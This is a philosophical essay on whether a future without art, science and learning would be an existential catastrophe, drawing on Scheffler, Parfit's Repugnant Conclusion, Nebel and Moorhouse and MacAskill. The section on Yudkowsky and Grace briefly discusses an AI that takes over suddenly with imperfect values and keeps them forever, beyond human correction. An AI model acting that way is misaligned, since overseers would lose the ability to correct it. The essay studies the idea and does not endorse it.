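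Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argues that our activities depend on such continuations more than we realise. He asks how you would live if you knew you would have a normal lifespan, but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks that cancer research would seem much less worthwhile, and that many creative and scholarly projects might too.

Part of this reaction is horror at the early deaths of people we love. To set that aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humanity has become infertile and is gradually dying out, though nobody has to die early. He still expects widespread apathy and despair, and suggests that even reading a novel or trying to understand quantum mechanics might become less rewarding. He concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.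 He acknowledges that he is speculating about how people would react.

In a contented version of Scheffler's story, everyone painlessly loses all interest in art, science and learning, and all memory of them, thirty days after your death. A cancer researcher could carry on, because people would still want a cure. A mathematician working on a problem that might take two centuries would have less reason to continue, as would a composer who hoped that later generations would hear her music. Scheffler also thinks people want to feel that they would be at home in the world after their death. Many of us would not feel that way about a world of friendly people who had never heard of most of what we cared about.

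Other philosophers think we owe something to the dead. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue that causing human extinction would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it, because it would wrong our forebears who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity by making their sacrifices less worthwhile.

A similar argument applies to the people who chose the treatment of 2100. Suppose a librarian died carrying manuscripts out of a burning city so that later generations could read them. Her sacrifice achieves less if everyone stops reading. Suppose also that a doctor died fighting a plague so that later generations would be healthy. The contented future doesn't diminish what the doctor achieved, since its people are healthy. Both sacrifices would achieve less if humanity went extinct.

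In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects that Kaczmarek and Beard's argument is ambiguous about what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. If people read the manuscripts for two centuries before the treatment, perhaps that was benefit enough. She also objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume without support that people can benefit from being brought into existence. This second objection seems to apply to the contented future too, even though people go on being born. The readers of 2300 would have been people like Clara, who now never exist, so it is hard to say that the treatment withholds a benefit from them without making the same assumption.

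Knutzen is sceptical about duties to the dead and thinks Scheffler puts too much emphasis on preserving what we already value. Knutzen develops a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, suggesting that extinction would be bad partly because it would leave important business unfinished. Science is like a relay race run over many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they don't live to see. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and people can make progress towards it.

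Knutzen assumes that art has no such goal, so it can be worth continuing but can't be completed. Unfinished business could therefore explain why losing science would be bad, but not why losing music would be. It would not explain why losing science would be bad either if scientists had already learned everything they could.

### After everyone who cared has died

By 2300, everyone who ever valued art or science is dead. This doesn't undermine Kaczmarek and Beard's argument, which concerns obligations to the dead. But a wrong also requires a wrongdoer. The adults of 2100 may have wronged the librarian, but Ben does not wrong her by failing to read books he has never heard of. If a pollutant had destroyed everyone's interest in reading, nobody would have wronged her at all. So obligations to the past explain, at most, why it was wrong to choose the treatment, not what is bad about the million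 years that follow.

Scheffler's argument applies mainly to people who see the loss coming. If it comes without warning, the composers of 2090 work as happily as ever. They may still have cared about something that didn't happen, and Scheffler insists that people in his doomsday story care about the destruction itself, not just their own distress. But the contented people have no similar problem, because they enjoy playing cards and can be confident that others will play after they are gone.

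Scheffler's account of valuing could even support the contented future once it has begun. He thinks that wanting something to last is almost part of valuing it. People who value their card games would then have a reason to protect them from anyone who tried to replace them with opera. But his account describes how people value things, and it fits lovers of cards as well as lovers of opera, so it doesn't show which tradition is better.

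Adams and Knutzen have more to say about 2300, because neither makes the value of science depend on what people alive then think of it. If Adams's visitors from another planet opened the vault, they could recognise an inquiry that had stopped halfway. Still, not every abandoned project is a loss. Alchemists never learned to turn lead into gold, and nobody thinks chemists should have kept trying out of respect for them.

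Knutzen accepts that there is no reason to complete a worthless project, and that being closer to the end doesn't by itself make a project worth completing. The interruption of science is therefore bad only if understanding nature is valuable independently of the work already done. That work may add to the value, since people who had never begun science would have nothing to finish, but it isn't enough on its own.

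### Changing projects after reflection

People sometimes have good reasons to give up what their ancestors cared about. Suppose again that the adults of 2100 choose contentment freely, after years of thought and with accurate information. If our descendants have a duty to continue our projects, these adults have done something wrong. But if every generation may choose its own projects, it is hard to see how they have betrayed anyone.

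Adams discusses a smaller case of the same kind, taken from Parfit. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals arranges to give the peasants the estates he will inherit. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he makes his wife promise never to let him revoke the gift, even if he later asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, it seems she could reasonably refuse. Parfit suggests that the younger self to whom she made the promise no longer exists, and so cannot release her from it.

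Adams reverses the politics of Parfit's nobleman example. A young and very conservative couple agree that the wife will never let her husband give land to the peasants, and both later become liberals. Adams thinks she is now free to agree to the gift. If she had made the promise to her husband's late father, she would still have some obligation that her husband could not cancel, although the good of giving the land away might outweigh it. Adams concludes that our verdict on Parfit's nobleman depends heavily on our sympathy with the ideals he has lost.

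The same seems true of humanity. Like the couple, the adults of 2100 can release one another from ambitions that were only their own. They can't release themselves from any obligations they have to the dead, but a good enough reason could outweigh those obligations. Whether contentment is a good enough reason depends on how valuable art and science were.

A duty to continue the projects of the dead would be absurd if it ignored whether those projects were valuable. Past generations gave their lives for crusades and royal dynasties as well as for libraries, and nobody has a duty to restart the crusades.

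None of these views therefore forbids people to change their projects after reflection. Adams's traditions can develop in new directions, and Knutzen allows new projects and offers only a reason that other reasons can outweigh. But people who think each generation should choose its own projects can still object to the treatment because it is permanent.

### The welfarist reply

Welfarists think that only welfare can make one outcome better than another. They would object to all these arguments that value which benefits nobody gives us no reason to act. Knutzen offers a good example on their behalf. Suppose that people could form a vast chain of lights whose pattern would look beautiful from space, but nobody will ever see it and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it. This seems pointless. A welfarist might say that progress in art and science is a similar pattern, spread over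 time instead of space, and is just as pointless unless it makes someone's life better.

"Benefits nobody" could mean that no particular person ends up better off than they would otherwise have been, but then the reply would rule out too much. Like the treatment of 2100, using up natural resources now would leave nobody in the distant future worse off than they would have been, yet almost everyone thinks we should conserve resources for later generations. A welfarist who agrees has to say that an outcome is better if the people who live in it are better off than the people who would otherwise have lived, even when it is better for none of them. She can then also prefer Clara's world to Ben's if she thinks Clara has the better life.

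The disagreement is clearer if Ben and Clara have equal welfare. Knutzen replies that calling art and science pointless in this case only restates welfarism. Knutzen adds that, unlike the lights, science pursues something of genuine value, people can identify with it, and taking part can give meaning to their lives. This is only partly convincing, because a welfarist can count meaning as something good for the people who have it. The remaining claim is that understanding has value of its own, which the welfarist denies.

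Moore's organic wholes provide a better answer. Even if the unseen lights and the sealed library are worthless because nobody appreciates them, the value of something people do appreciate may be more than the benefit to them. Suppose a mathematician spends ten anxious years on a beautiful proof that a few colleagues enjoy, and total welfare would have been slightly higher if she had taken up gardening. Many people would think the proof was still worth the effort.

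Knutzen supports this with the work of the philosopher Susan Wolf, who distinguishes meaning from happiness. Parents want their child's life to be meaningful enough, but not as meaningful as possible at the expense of everything else good for the child. Meaning therefore differs from welfare, and it could make sense to give up some welfare for something meaningful. A welfarist can say that the mathematician made a mistake, or that the proof was better for her than it felt. Neither answer is absurd, but anyone who finds both unconvincing has some reason to think that art and science have impersonal value.

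Knutzen allows that welfare might almost always outweigh the value of art and science. If so, a contented future whose people were as well off as Clara would still lack something, but it would keep most of its value and would not be an existential catastrophe. It would be one only if the missing art and science were worth more than all the happiness, love and friendship its people still had.

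## Parfit's world of muzak and potatoes

If each contented life, with its happiness, love and friendship, adds a fixed amount of value to the world, enough of these lives will outweigh the loss of all art and science. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) tests this reasoning on an extreme case, a world he calls Z, which has an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. They never suffer, but the only good things in their lives are potatoes and muzak, the bland recorded music played in shops and lifts.

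### Ten trillion drab lives

On the total principle, other things being equal, the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of happiness, or of whatever else makes life worth living. Suppose that ten billion people in world A have lives worth 100 units each, a trillion in total. If each life in Z is worth 0.1 units, ten trillion people there also have a trillion units in total. Adding one more person then makes Z better than A. Parfit compares Z to a vast heap of milk bottles that each contain one drop but together can hold more milk than a smaller number of full bottles.

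Parfit uses the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" for the general claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a population of ten billion people, however excellent their lives. He thinks most of us find this very hard to believe.

Nobody could create Z in practice. Even a life barely worth living takes a lot of food, shelter and care, so spreading resources that thinly would waste most of them. Parfit doesn't think this impossibility defends the total principle. Similarly, someone who believed that only suffering matters would have to say that painlessly destroying all life would be best, and it would be no defence that we can't do it. He also thinks Z is a fairer test than Nozick's Utility Monster, a creature that gets so much happiness from resources that utilitarians should give it everything. We can't imagine a life millions of times better than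 ours, but we can imagine a drab life and then suppose there are very many of them.

Defenders of the total principle sometimes reply that people can't grasp large numbers, and so underestimate how much good trillions of drab lives contain. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, answers that people believe no number of such lives would be enough, and that they can understand this belief without picturing any particular number. This only partly answers the objection, since a failure to grasp how small goods add up could be what leads someone to believe that no number is enough.

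Even without the total principle, the problem remains if each life worth living makes the world a little better, because the small amounts can add up. One response is that each extra life adds less than the one before, so that their combined value never passes some limit. Parfit objects that we can't say this about lives of agony, since the billionth is as bad as the first. Another response is that a life adds value only above some critical level, such as being reasonably good. But if lives below that level add nothing, it makes no difference whether billions of people have lives that are almost reasonably good or barely tolerable. Parfit concludes that we should let every good life count, without any limit on the total, and still deny that enough drab lives could be better than A.

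### The loss of Mozart

Parfit's 1986 essay also reaches the Repugnant Conclusion without the total principle, through a long series of changes that each look like improvements. Some of the changes make everyone better off and add a great many new people whose lives are worth living. In the others, the best-off people lose a little and an equal number of worse-off people gain much more. If we repeat these changes often enough, we end up with a vast population whose lives are all barely worth living.

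Parfit finds nothing wrong with making everyone better off while adding good lives, so he looks for a fault in the redistribution. Suppose the first redistribution eliminates Mozart's music, the second Haydn's, the third Venice and the fourth Verona. A perfectionist can say that losing Mozart makes things worse, even though total welfare rises because some people gain far more than others lose. On this view, the best things in life have a special weight beyond their benefits to each person.

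Parfit explains that the best-off people could lose Mozart and be only slightly worse off, because many extra performances of Haydn might nearly make up for a few missing performances of Mozart. Losing Mozart could then be very bad without being very bad for anyone, so Parfit's perfectionism relies on the impersonal value of art.

The perfectionist has to object early in the series, because by the end the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*. The next change might replace it with a worse one, and nobody could plausibly deny people large benefits to prevent that.

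Critics might call this elitist, since the people who would keep Mozart are the best off. Parfit thinks it would be morally monstrous to care most about the best-off people, but he denies that perfectionists do. Suppose that everyone in a larger population is worse off than everyone in a smaller one, but only because they hear good music a few times in their lives instead of often. If the music they hear is slightly better than the smaller population's, Parfit would no longer think the larger population worse, but an elitist still would.

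This shows that the two views are different, but not that perfectionism is harmless to the poor. If only the rich can hear Mozart, saving his music means refusing large benefits to people who need them, and they lose those benefits even if the music isn't saved for the sake of the rich. The charge has less force against someone who wants to preserve art in the contented future, where everyone is already comfortable.

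Parfit was more worried about continuity. Cardinal Newman held that no amount of pain could be as bad as the smallest sin, but he was comparing two very different kinds of thing. Mozart and muzak also seem different in kind, but Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other music is nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. It is hard to believe that the best music is worth more than any amount of music that is almost as good.

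A choice about a single life makes the view more attractive. Parfit compares a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, with a Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes. If a year of ecstasy is worth a thousand drab years, the drab life, which never ends, contains more value after 100,000 years. He would still choose the century, and thinks many people would agree. But this only supports ranking the best things above the very worst of the good ones, while his answer to the series also requires ranking Mozart above Haydn. He admits that perfectionism sometimes seems crazy to him.

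### The inhabitants of Drab Z

Thirty years later, Parfit decided that he had described Z too simply. If its people were like us, some would make their lives fairly good by composing long poems in their heads or thinking about intellectual problems. Some political prisoners have lived fairly good lives in solitary confinement. Other people would find such conditions worse than not existing. Hardly anyone would have a life with nothing bad in it and almost nothing good.

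He therefore supposes that the inhabitants of Drab Z, as he now calls it, have much simpler minds than ours. Their pleasures might be like those of cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun. Another version of Z contains human beings who never develop beyond infancy. They are much like Nagel's patient, except that he once had an adult mind.

Venkatesh (2020) points out in *Repugnance and Perfection* that a person with an ordinary mind and nothing but muzak and potatoes would be very bored, and boredom is bad. Readers can easily imagine themselves as such a person by mistake, and that life would be worse than life in Drab Z. An EA Forum post, *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't*, compares Z's inhabitants to enlightened Buddhists in a "tranquil nirvana". This makes Z too attractive, because enlightenment is an achievement, and a creature with the mind of a lizard hasn't achieved it.

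The same correction applies to the contented future. If Ben's people have ordinary human minds, some of them will probably start making up songs and wondering about the stars. A future that permanently lacks art and science is more plausible if their minds have changed. But the change can be much smaller than in Drab Z, since they still fall in love, tell jokes and bring up children. Someone appalled by Drab Z may be thinking mainly of the missing love and friendship, so their reaction is poor evidence about how bad a future would be if it had lost only art, science and learning.

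### Imprecise comparisons

The worry about continuity also leads to a simpler argument for Z, which Parfit calls the Continuum Argument. World B has many more people than world A, all very slightly worse off, and it would be better than A. World C is better than B for the same reason, and so on to Z. Because "better than" is transitive (if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A), Z is better than A.

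To resist this, he defends a form of lexical superiority, on which enough excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, even though each extra drab life adds some value. The usual objection is that this superiority would have to begin between two neighbouring worlds in the series. No number of lives just below that point could make up for the lives just above it, although the two kinds of life are almost the same.

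Parfit replies that most important comparisons of value are imprecise. Five minutes of ecstasy can't be exactly 7.6 times as good as ten hours of amusement. He also asks, using an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. The question makes sense, because Einstein was clearly a greater genius than many bad composers, but it would be absurd to conclude that he and Bach might be exactly equal. They are at most imprecisely equal, and even someone who knew everything about both men would find no exact answer.

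When comparisons are imprecise, "not worse than" isn't transitive, and neither is "not better than". Suppose that a career as a fairly successful writer would be no worse for you than a career as a doctor, and that being a doctor would be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Being the less successful writer would still obviously be worse than being the more successful one. Both relations would be transitive if the value of each career were a position on a line, like a height.

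Parfit then denies that B is better than A. He argues that the extra people and the lower quality of life are so different in kind that the two worlds are only imprecisely equal. The same is true of B and C, and of every neighbouring pair down to Z. Because imprecise equality is not transitive, A can still be better than Z, however many people Z contains.

He gives a similar argument about people who stop developing at different ages. The best adult lives need not be lexically better than the best lives of people who stop at 12, which need not be lexically better than the best lives of people who stop at 11, and so on down to infancy. The best adult lives can still be lexically better than the lives of permanent babies, because the superiority emerges gradually rather than at a particular age.

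If each extra drab life adds the same amount of value, the total should eventually pass any number we choose to represent A. Parfit accepts that lexical superiority makes no sense in terms of numbers, and concludes that numbers are the wrong way to represent this kind of value. His position is consistent, but it gives up the arithmetic that made the total principle so clear.

Another argument is more relevant to the contented future, because one of its steps compares populations of the same size. It starts with a world of ten billion people at level 100. In a second world, Alpha, ten billion people are at level 200 and a million times as many others are at level 1. World Y has as many people as Alpha, all at level 2. Alpha seems better than the original world, since the ten billion are much better off and everyone else has a life worth living. Y seems better than Alpha, since it is perfectly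 equal and has nearly twice the total welfare. If both claims are true, a world with a vast number of people at level 2 is better than one with ten billion at level 100.

Parfit thinks Y is worse than Alpha, even though it has just as many people and they have more welfare, more fairly shared. His reason is that at level 2 there is no art or science, no deep love or friendship, and nobody is morally good or brings up children well. He leaves open whether we should choose Alpha if we could create either world. Someone might think that Y would be worse but that we ought to create it anyway, because of the benefits to its people.

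Parfit had originally suggested that differences in population size make worlds hard to compare precisely. That would not help with Alpha and Y. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius recalls urging him to appeal instead to conflicts between values, such as quality and total welfare, which can also arise between populations of equal size. Parfit adopted this view at the last minute, so Arrhenius's published criticism was of a position Parfit had just abandoned.

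A final version is harder to answer. Suppose that ten billion people are at level 101 and a million times as many are at level 95. Now move everyone to level 99. The best lives get slightly worse, while vastly more people gain. Parfit has to deny that this is an improvement, because if it is, similar improvements lead all the way to Z. He concedes that his denial isn't plausible in itself, but defends it as less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. This defence will persuade only people already very sure that Z is worse than A.

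In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang also wants to stop the slide somewhere between A and Z, but thinks that Parfit's appeal to imprecision can't answer every argument of this kind. She proposes that some neighbouring worlds are on a par, which she considers a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her solution too requires us to deny that every small step is an improvement.

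### Barely good lives that keep the best things

Lives can be barely worth living for many reasons, even if they include Mozart's music. Venkatesh describes lives like that of the biblical Job, which are excellent until a long period of misery almost cancels out the good, and lives like Cinderella's, in which the misery comes first. His best example is people who do everything that the people in A do, and enjoy the same art, nature and friendships, but have a constant background pain that makes each life only just good overall.

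Venkatesh therefore separates two claims. The weaker is that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of barely good lives would be better. The stronger is that this holds for any kind of barely good life, provided there are enough of them. Perfectionists can reject the stronger claim, because no number of drab lives contains any art. But they have a reason to accept the weaker one, because a much larger population of people in mild pain could include more great composers, who might also write better music by learning from one another. Beard similarly argues in *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) that perfectionism neither avoids the Repugnant Conclusion nor fully explains why it is repugnant.

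This is a serious problem for Parfit's strategy, because someone who still prefers A to trillions of music lovers in pain must care about how well each person's life goes, as well as about the best things in life. It is a much smaller problem for the perfectionist case against the contented future, where life is pleasant but the best things are missing. If anything, these examples help to separate the two concerns, since a person could object to low welfare but not to missing art, or the reverse.

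Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that Parfit's view leads back to something very like Z. In one imagined world, each person lives for only one minute, but that minute is just like a minute in A. These lives differ from the lives in A only in length and number, so the comparison should be precise, and enough of them would be better than A. In a second world, each of these people gets an extra hundred years of muzak and potatoes, with the minute of ecstasy scattered through them. They have lost nothing and gained a long, mildly good life, so this world should be better still. By transitivity it is better than A, yet barely distinguishable from Drab Z.

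Parfit had considered something similar in 1986, a version of Z in which each person has one of the best experiences or activities once in their life. He still found it hard to believe that this would be better than A, but he found it less repugnant than a world where the best things had gone altogether. Fanciullo doubts that anyone who is truly repelled by Z will feel much better about it because of one extra minute.

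Fanciullo's argument works well for ecstasy, which may be just as good for a minute as for a year, but it is less convincing for science or art. If a mathematician's ten years of work on a proof were cut into more than five million one-minute lives, each person would feel like someone in the middle of a great discovery, because Fanciullo gives them the memories that go with their minute. But nearly all of these memories would be false, and nobody would have spent ten years discovering anything. People who value only the quality of experience can't object to this, but those who value the discovery itself can say that the minutes were not as good as the life they came from, in which case the argument fails at its first step.

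### Welfare that doesn't fit on one scale

In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel (2022) tries to keep the idea that more welfare is always better while avoiding the conclusion that Z would be preferable. He starts from the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart's comparison of a million years of knowledge, virtue and love with the life of an oyster-like creature that feels only slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart thought the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough. Nebel replies that this assumes we can measure all welfare on a single scale, as we measure milk.

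Nebel instead gives each life two scores, one for important goods and one for trivial goods. The important ones might include knowledge, virtue and friendship, and the trivial ones mild pleasures. We add up each score separately across a population. On the simplest version, we compare the important totals first and look at the trivial ones only to break a tie. Ten billion excellent lives then contain more welfare than any number of drab ones. So Nebel can say that Z contains less welfare, whereas Parfit's perfectionist says that Z is worse although it may contain more.

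The simplest version is too extreme, because it makes a single excellent life better than any number of drab ones. It is hard to avoid this while still holding that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones. Suppose a million drab lives are at least as good as one excellent life. If what a life adds doesn't depend on who else exists, then ten billion times a million drab lives are at least as good as ten billion excellent ones.

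Nebel's solution allows some populations to be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other, and sets thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each excellent life contains one important unit and each drab life one trivial unit. A gain of more than a million important units outweighs any loss of trivial units, while a smaller gain outweighs a loss of up to a thousand trivial units for each important one. One excellent life is then better than 500 drab lives, but neither better nor worse than 2,000. Ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones.

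The exact thresholds look arbitrary, but Nebel thinks this is the familiar problem of vagueness. Likewise, there is no obvious point at which a slightly worse life stops being excellent, but some lives are clearly excellent and others clearly are not.

Risk is a greater problem. Nebel adapts an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer, in which we can give money to an art school that might produce some great artists or to a charity that will certainly give millions of people lollipops. If any chance of great art outweighs any number of lollipops, we should give everything to the art school even if its chance of success is one in a trillion. If great art outweighs lollipops only when it is certain, its importance never affects what we should do, because nobody can be certain of producing a masterpiece. On Nebel's view, we may support the art school however small its chance, but we are required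 to only when the expected gain in important goods is large enough. He admits that this seems too permissive when the chance is tiny, though he thinks tiny chances cause trouble for every theory. He also now seriously doubts whether goods can be incomparable in the way his view requires.

### Numbers and the contented future

Lives in Ben's world are much better than lives in Z, so far fewer people are needed to make up for what his world lacks. Suppose again that an average life is worth 60 in Ben's world and 90 in Clara's. Ten billion people like Clara have 900 billion units of welfare in total. On the additive total view, a world with more than fifteen billion people like Ben would be better.

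But the contented future need not contain more people. If both worlds have ten billion people in each generation and last equally long, the total view favours the world with the better lives. That is Clara's world as long as her life is better than Ben's, but it would be Ben's if contentment made his life worth 91. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can therefore still think the loss of art is harmful, but must accept that a larger population, or an equally large one that lasted longer, could make up for it.

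On a lexical view, no number of contented people could make up for the loss if art and science are lexically superior to everything those people have. This condition is very demanding. Parfit's list of the best things in life includes the best relationships between people, and the contented future keeps those. Someone can agree with him that no number of lizards in the sun would be better than A, and still think that ten trillion people who love their friends and children would be better than ten billion who also have string quartets. Anyone who denies this has to hold that no amount of love could make up for the loss of art and science. Parfit's 1986 perfectionism implies something like this, but on that view even losing Mozart while Haydn remains is objectionable.

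His comparison of Alpha with Y is more useful, because both worlds have the same number of people. It suggests that a world without art can be worse even if its people have more welfare. But Y has also lost love, friendship and moral goodness. If its people kept these and lost only art, science and learning, the fall in quality would be much smaller, and the two worlds might be only imprecisely equal. Nobody could then say what fraction of the future's value had been lost, and Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe depends on that fraction.

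## Yudkowsky's future without boredom

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that losing a single kind of good can destroy nearly all of the future's value. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, across as much of the universe as it can reach. It never suffers, but Yudkowsky thinks its future is almost worthless. If he is right, losing art and science could destroy more than a modest fraction of the future's value, even if they are only a few goods among many.

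Yudkowsky hopes for a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand. He fears a dull future, and expects one unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail. He is thinking mainly of AI, but people who edited their own brains could also bring about such a future.

### From one missing value to an empty future

Yudkowsky says that a full defence of his claim would draw on about three-quarters of the blog posts he had written by then, and he doesn't attempt one. But the essay contains most of an argument, which starts from the idea that valuable things exist only because someone who values them acts to produce them. A mind that wants each moment to be as good as possible, and doesn't mind repetition, will explore only as long as exploring leads to better moments.

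Suppose a mind without boredom has a trillion hours ahead of it, and after a million hours of searching it has found one experience worth 100 and another worth 99. A human would alternate between them, but this mind has no reason to choose the second again, because each hour of it would be worth one unit less. So although its values differ from ours in only one respect, it ends up with no variety.

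It would also never correct this, because nothing has gone wrong by its own values. Yudkowsky considers the reply that boredom evolved because it is useful, so minds without it would lose out to rivals. He answers that usefulness justifies only an efficient amount of exploration, whereas humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. That seems right for a mind with no rivals, as in the contented future. If there were rivals who kept inventing things, exploring might always remain useful, and competition could preserve something like curiosity.

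All of this predicts only what the mind would do. To conclude that its future is nearly worthless, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that the trillionth replay adds almost no value. He offers little argument for this premise beyond the example itself.

His second example is a mind that seeks the feeling of having made a discovery, found a lover or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether any of it happened. It turns itself into an experience machine. He writes of the danger, "A single blow and all value shatters", but adds that only some losses would have this effect.

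### What art and discovery add

It isn't obvious that losing art and science would destroy most of the future's expected value. In *In Praise of Boredom*, another essay from 2009, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would most clearly do so. He adds that if aliens had evolved just these few things, we might want to be friends with them. Ben's people have all three. They love one another, are conscious, and would complain if someone dealt them the same hand all evening. But *Value is Fragile* ends with a longer description of a civilisation worth wanting, which includes learning and discovering.

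Both lists make sense if art and discovery matter largely as sources of novelty. What counts as novelty is subtle, as MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, explains in a summary. People don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, but they do want to get bored with replaying a level of a video game, and changing the colour of its pixels doesn't make it a new game.

A new deal of cards could pose a new problem or just change the superficial details of an old one. Playing for four hours a night over seventy years takes about 100,000 hours, and a good player may run out of things to learn long before the end. Mathematicians are less likely to run out, because a new theorem often raises questions that nobody could have asked before. Composers, too, can invent new kinds of music as well as new tunes.

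Still, each generation of card players starts afresh, so perhaps nobody in the contented future is ever bored. The repetition is between lives, and people in the year 900,000 spend their evenings much as Ben did. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a more extreme danger, a future of almost identical lives that are each excellent. If diversity matters, such a future loses nearly all its value.

If repetition made each generation add 1% less value than the one before, the roughly 33,000 generations in a million years would together be worth about as much as 100 generations like the first. That is about 0.3% of what they would be worth if repetition made no difference.

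This is hard to believe. If a woman enjoys her evening as much as Ben enjoyed his, her evening is just as good, no matter what people she has never heard of did before her. Parfit's objection that the billionth life of agony is as bad as the first applies to generations too. A more plausible view is that repetition reduces only the part of a life's value that comes from doing something new.

### The hedonist's answer

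A hedonist can reject the premise about repetition. If every replay is exactly as enjoyable as the first, the trillionth is worth just as much. As with Drab Z, readers who find this future appalling may be imagining their own boredom. On the hedonist's view, giving up hours worth 100 for the sake of variety would only make this future worse.

*Against Against Boredom* quotes a suggestion that we might eventually edit boredom out of our lives, once technology no longer improves them enough to make up for imperfect pleasure. The post replies with a toy moral theory in which an agent tries to keep as many future states as possible within its reach. An objection in the discussion of the post is that removing boredom serves our feelings at the expense of our well-being, because boredom makes us accept a temporary loss for something better later. A more practical point is that we can fill the world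 with interesting things and leave boredom alone, just as we can prevent pain without removing the ability to feel it.

A hedonist can deny that having more options makes anyone better off. Options are useful for finding something better, and the mind Yudkowsky imagines has finished looking. But the objection is good advice for anyone who might still have something better to find. People who removed their boredom too early could settle for an experience worth 60 and never feel the need to look for one worth 100.

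### How fragile value is

Katja Grace, who also works on AI, doubts that value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests. She points out that the usual examples leave out a whole value, like a description of a face that omits the nostrils. She expects a machine that learned human values from data to make smaller errors, and thinks the future might still be wonderful, though not the best possible. She also thinks the argument assumes that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its first set of values forever. If AI gained influence slowly, people could correct it along the way.

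These are good reasons to think that Yudkowsky's future is less likely than he believes. They are less reassuring about the contented future, where we assume that the loss is complete and permanent.

Grace's doubt that a small error has to mean losing everything is more relevant. In Yudkowsky's example, the damage spreads because a powerful mind sacrifices everything else to the one experience it ranks highest. Ben's people don't pursue anything so ruthlessly. So even if Yudkowsky is right about his example, it doesn't follow that removing one kind of good from a human society destroys most of what remains.

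### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill explain more exactly how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. They define a best feasible future as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of a best feasible future's value, and a mostly great one has at least 50%.

They then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free and wonderfully happy, with science still advancing and nature restored. Even this future might not be mostly great. For example, a broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable goods because they seemed unnatural or disruptive, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs.

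In their toy model, a future has *N* independent factors, each with a random score between 0 and 1, and its value is the product of the scores. The expected average of the scores is 0.5 for any *N*, but the expected value of the future is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, that is about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, about 7% of the value of one better than 99.9% of them (0.48).

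A single low score can greatly reduce the product of several scores. A footnote in the full series, published by the research organisation Forethought, gives six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be about 0.71.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's overall wellbeing may be closer to that of someone with an average life than to that of someone with one of the best lives. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because depression also stops people from enjoying their friends, food and work. It lowers several parts of wellbeing at once, so simply adding up the parts would also explain the result. Losing art and science needn't lower anything else, and we are supposing that Ben's people enjoy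 their friends as much as ever.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures with negative value, since no score can fall below zero. Allowing negative scores would create another problem because the model multiplies them. A future that was bad in two ways, scoring −0.5 on each, would get +0.25 and count as good.

The same post argues that if there were hundreds of factors, the average future might have only about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, so improving the future would matter astronomically more than surviving. This probably overstates the gap, at least in the toy model, because nobody would get hundreds of factors right at once, and so the best feasible future would also score very close to zero.

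In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that measuring futures as fractions of the best feasible value can make one with a hundred-thousandth of that value sound barren. He thinks it would be a mistake to see it that way, since our own world with all the harm removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. The contented future could likewise be an existential catastrophe and still contain a vast amount of good, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the futures he describes contain hardly any.

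A future can also achieve only a tiny fraction of the attainable value because it is small. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the attainable value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A contented future that stayed on Earth would then lose almost all of that value, even if it kept art and science. To measure how much value is lost when art and science disappear, we have to compare futures of the same size.

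### Five equally important goods

The value of a future could depend on five equally important goods, such as happiness, love, freedom, justice, and a combined good of art, science and learning. Each good is scored, with 1 as its best level. The future's value is the average of the five scores on an additive measure and their product on a multiplicative one.

If the fifth good falls to a tenth of its best level while the others stay at 1, the additive measure gives (4 + 0.1)/5, or 82% of the future's value. The multiplicative measure gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1, or 10%. If the fifth good disappears, the additive measure gives 80% and the multiplicative measure gives zero.

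Whether this is an existential catastrophe therefore depends on how the goods combine. If the future would otherwise have been at its best, the loss is 20% on the additive measure, well below both thresholds that Greaves considers. On the multiplicative measure, the loss for the same lives is 100%, which passes both.

Other rules give different results. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the product, falls less than the product when a good is scarce, but it also falls to zero when a good is absent.

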